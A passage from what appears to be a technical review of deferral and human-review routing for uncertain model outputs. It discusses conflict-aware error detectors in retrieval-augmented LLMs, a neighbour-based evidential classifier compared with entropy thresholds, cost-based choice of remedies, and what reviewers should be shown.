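The gains are large, but the starting point was poor. When Llama 3.1 8B was given only the incorrect page, it improved from 30% to 64% at about 25% coverage, which is still far too low for health advice.

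Han and colleagues trained the detector on errors, without labels for conflict, although they describe its score as conflict-aware. Its biggest gains came with a single page, where the retrieved evidence contained no contradiction. They also trained a separate detector for each arrangement of documents, but in a real pipeline no one would know in advance that the only document was wrong. An alternative trained on drops in confidence did worse, with an AUROC of 0.46 when only the incorrect page was present. The results support training on errors more strongly than they support measuring conflict.

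### Comparing a case with similar ones

A threshold can also depend on how the model behaves on similar cases. *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares each new image with a separate set of labelled images and finds the three most similar.

The system runs the classifier many times on each image with parts of the network randomly switched off. The mass on a class is the 10th percentile of its probability over these runs, and the remainder goes to Θ. Dempster's rule combines the masses of the three neighbours. The system accepts the label if the neighbours support the same class and both the new image's mass and the neighbours' combined mass reach a minimum. This minimum is the same for every image, but the neighbours make the test stricter for some.

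The table compares this rule with an entropy threshold on 9,000 test images, for two pretrained networks, BiT and ViT. Each row uses the entropy threshold that led to the number of reviews closest to the rule's.

| Images and network | Neighbours: errors accepted | Reviews | Entropy: errors accepted | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, BiT | 104 | 2,290 | 121 | 2,324 |
| 10 classes, ViT | 38 | 1,253 | 44 | 1,320 |
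| 20 classes, BiT | 383 | 3,348 | 397 | 3,535 |
| 20 classes, ViT | 162 | 3,317 | 193 | 3,473 |
| 100 classes, BiT | 182 | 5,468 | 257 | 5,568 |
| 100 classes, ViT | 122 | 4,306 | 147 | 4,794 |

The neighbours reduced both errors and reviews in every row, though mostly by modest amounts. Using up to 50 neighbours instead of three made little difference.

The rule sends every image that fails the test to the same queue, so it doesn't separate the kinds of uncertainty. The neighbours provide some of the information needed to separate them. Three neighbours with confident but different labels suggest conflict, while three with most of their mass on Θ suggest ignorance. A router would have to look for these patterns before Dempster's rule combines the neighbours.

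### Would a trained predictor do better?

Measuring ignorance and conflict separately has a practical drawback, because two scores need two thresholds. Li and colleagues had to tune both of theirs on separate data, and a platform would need labelled examples of each kind to do the same. It can reduce this work by keeping its confidence threshold for deciding whether to defer, and using the ignorance and conflict scores only to choose where to send the output. A poor threshold on either of those scores then sends some cases to the wrong reviewer but doesn't let any extra errors through unreviewed.

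A more serious objection is that a trained predictor could use the same signals without anyone naming them. In the emotion experiment, the error predictor found slightly more errors than κ did. A platform with enough labelled errors therefore has little reason to prefer a conflict score when deciding whether to review a case. κ is more attractive when labelled errors are scarce, because the version not trained on errors still did much better than entropy.

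Predicting errors doesn't settle where a case should go, but a predictor can learn that too. As the survey of agents notes, the best deferral rule depends on how well the expert will do, so it need not defer the cases where the model is most uncertain. A platform could estimate, for every remedy:

expected cost = price of the remedy + cost of an error × chance of an error afterwards

It would then choose the cheapest remedy without classifying the case as ignorance or conflict. If the estimates are accurate, no router that relies on that classification can do better.

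The data is hard to get because ordinary records cover only the remedy chosen for each case. If every blurred photograph went back to the uploader, the platform can't tell how well a panel would have labelled them. It would have to send a small random share of deferred cases to each remedy and record the final label, its accuracy and the time it took. Measures of ignorance and conflict might help the predictor learn from fewer cases. The platform could test this by training the predictor with and without them and comparing the accuracy and time that result from its choices.

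No study discussed in this section did this with human reviewers. The experiments on emotions, health questions and images counted errors that a reviewer might have caught, but did not test whether anyone would have corrected them. The agent experiments used simulated users and reported final success rates and the number of steps or turns, but not human labour. In the cost example, routing by kind saves about 1 per case while a single error costs 50, so a trial would need a few thousand cases in each group to detect the difference reliably.

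### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer needs to know what is unresolved. For the damaged file, the screen could show that the image is unreadable and the caption is missing, list what the system has already tried, and include a button to request the original. For the party photograph, it could show the cheerful scene and the hostile words separately, each with the label it supports, next to the relevant part of the policy.

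An auditor can do more with three separate risk estimates and the passages behind them than with a summary number such as a κ of 0.4. Where documents disagree, the platform could vary which one appears first, since the order strongly affected the models. People may be less sensitive to order, but varying it takes no real effort.

Similar past cases can also help, and Gharoun and colleagues suggest showing them to reviewers with their correct labels. But these cases can also mislead. In one example, the classifier confidently labelled a lion as a fox, and all three similar cases were foxes. A reviewer who relied on them would have confirmed the error.

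The reviewer should also be able to change where an output is sent. If the platform labels the party photograph as a conflict between image and text but the reviewer notices that half of the caption is missing, they should be able to send it back for the full caption. The platform can record each correction as a labelled example of a case where it misjudged the kind of uncertainty.
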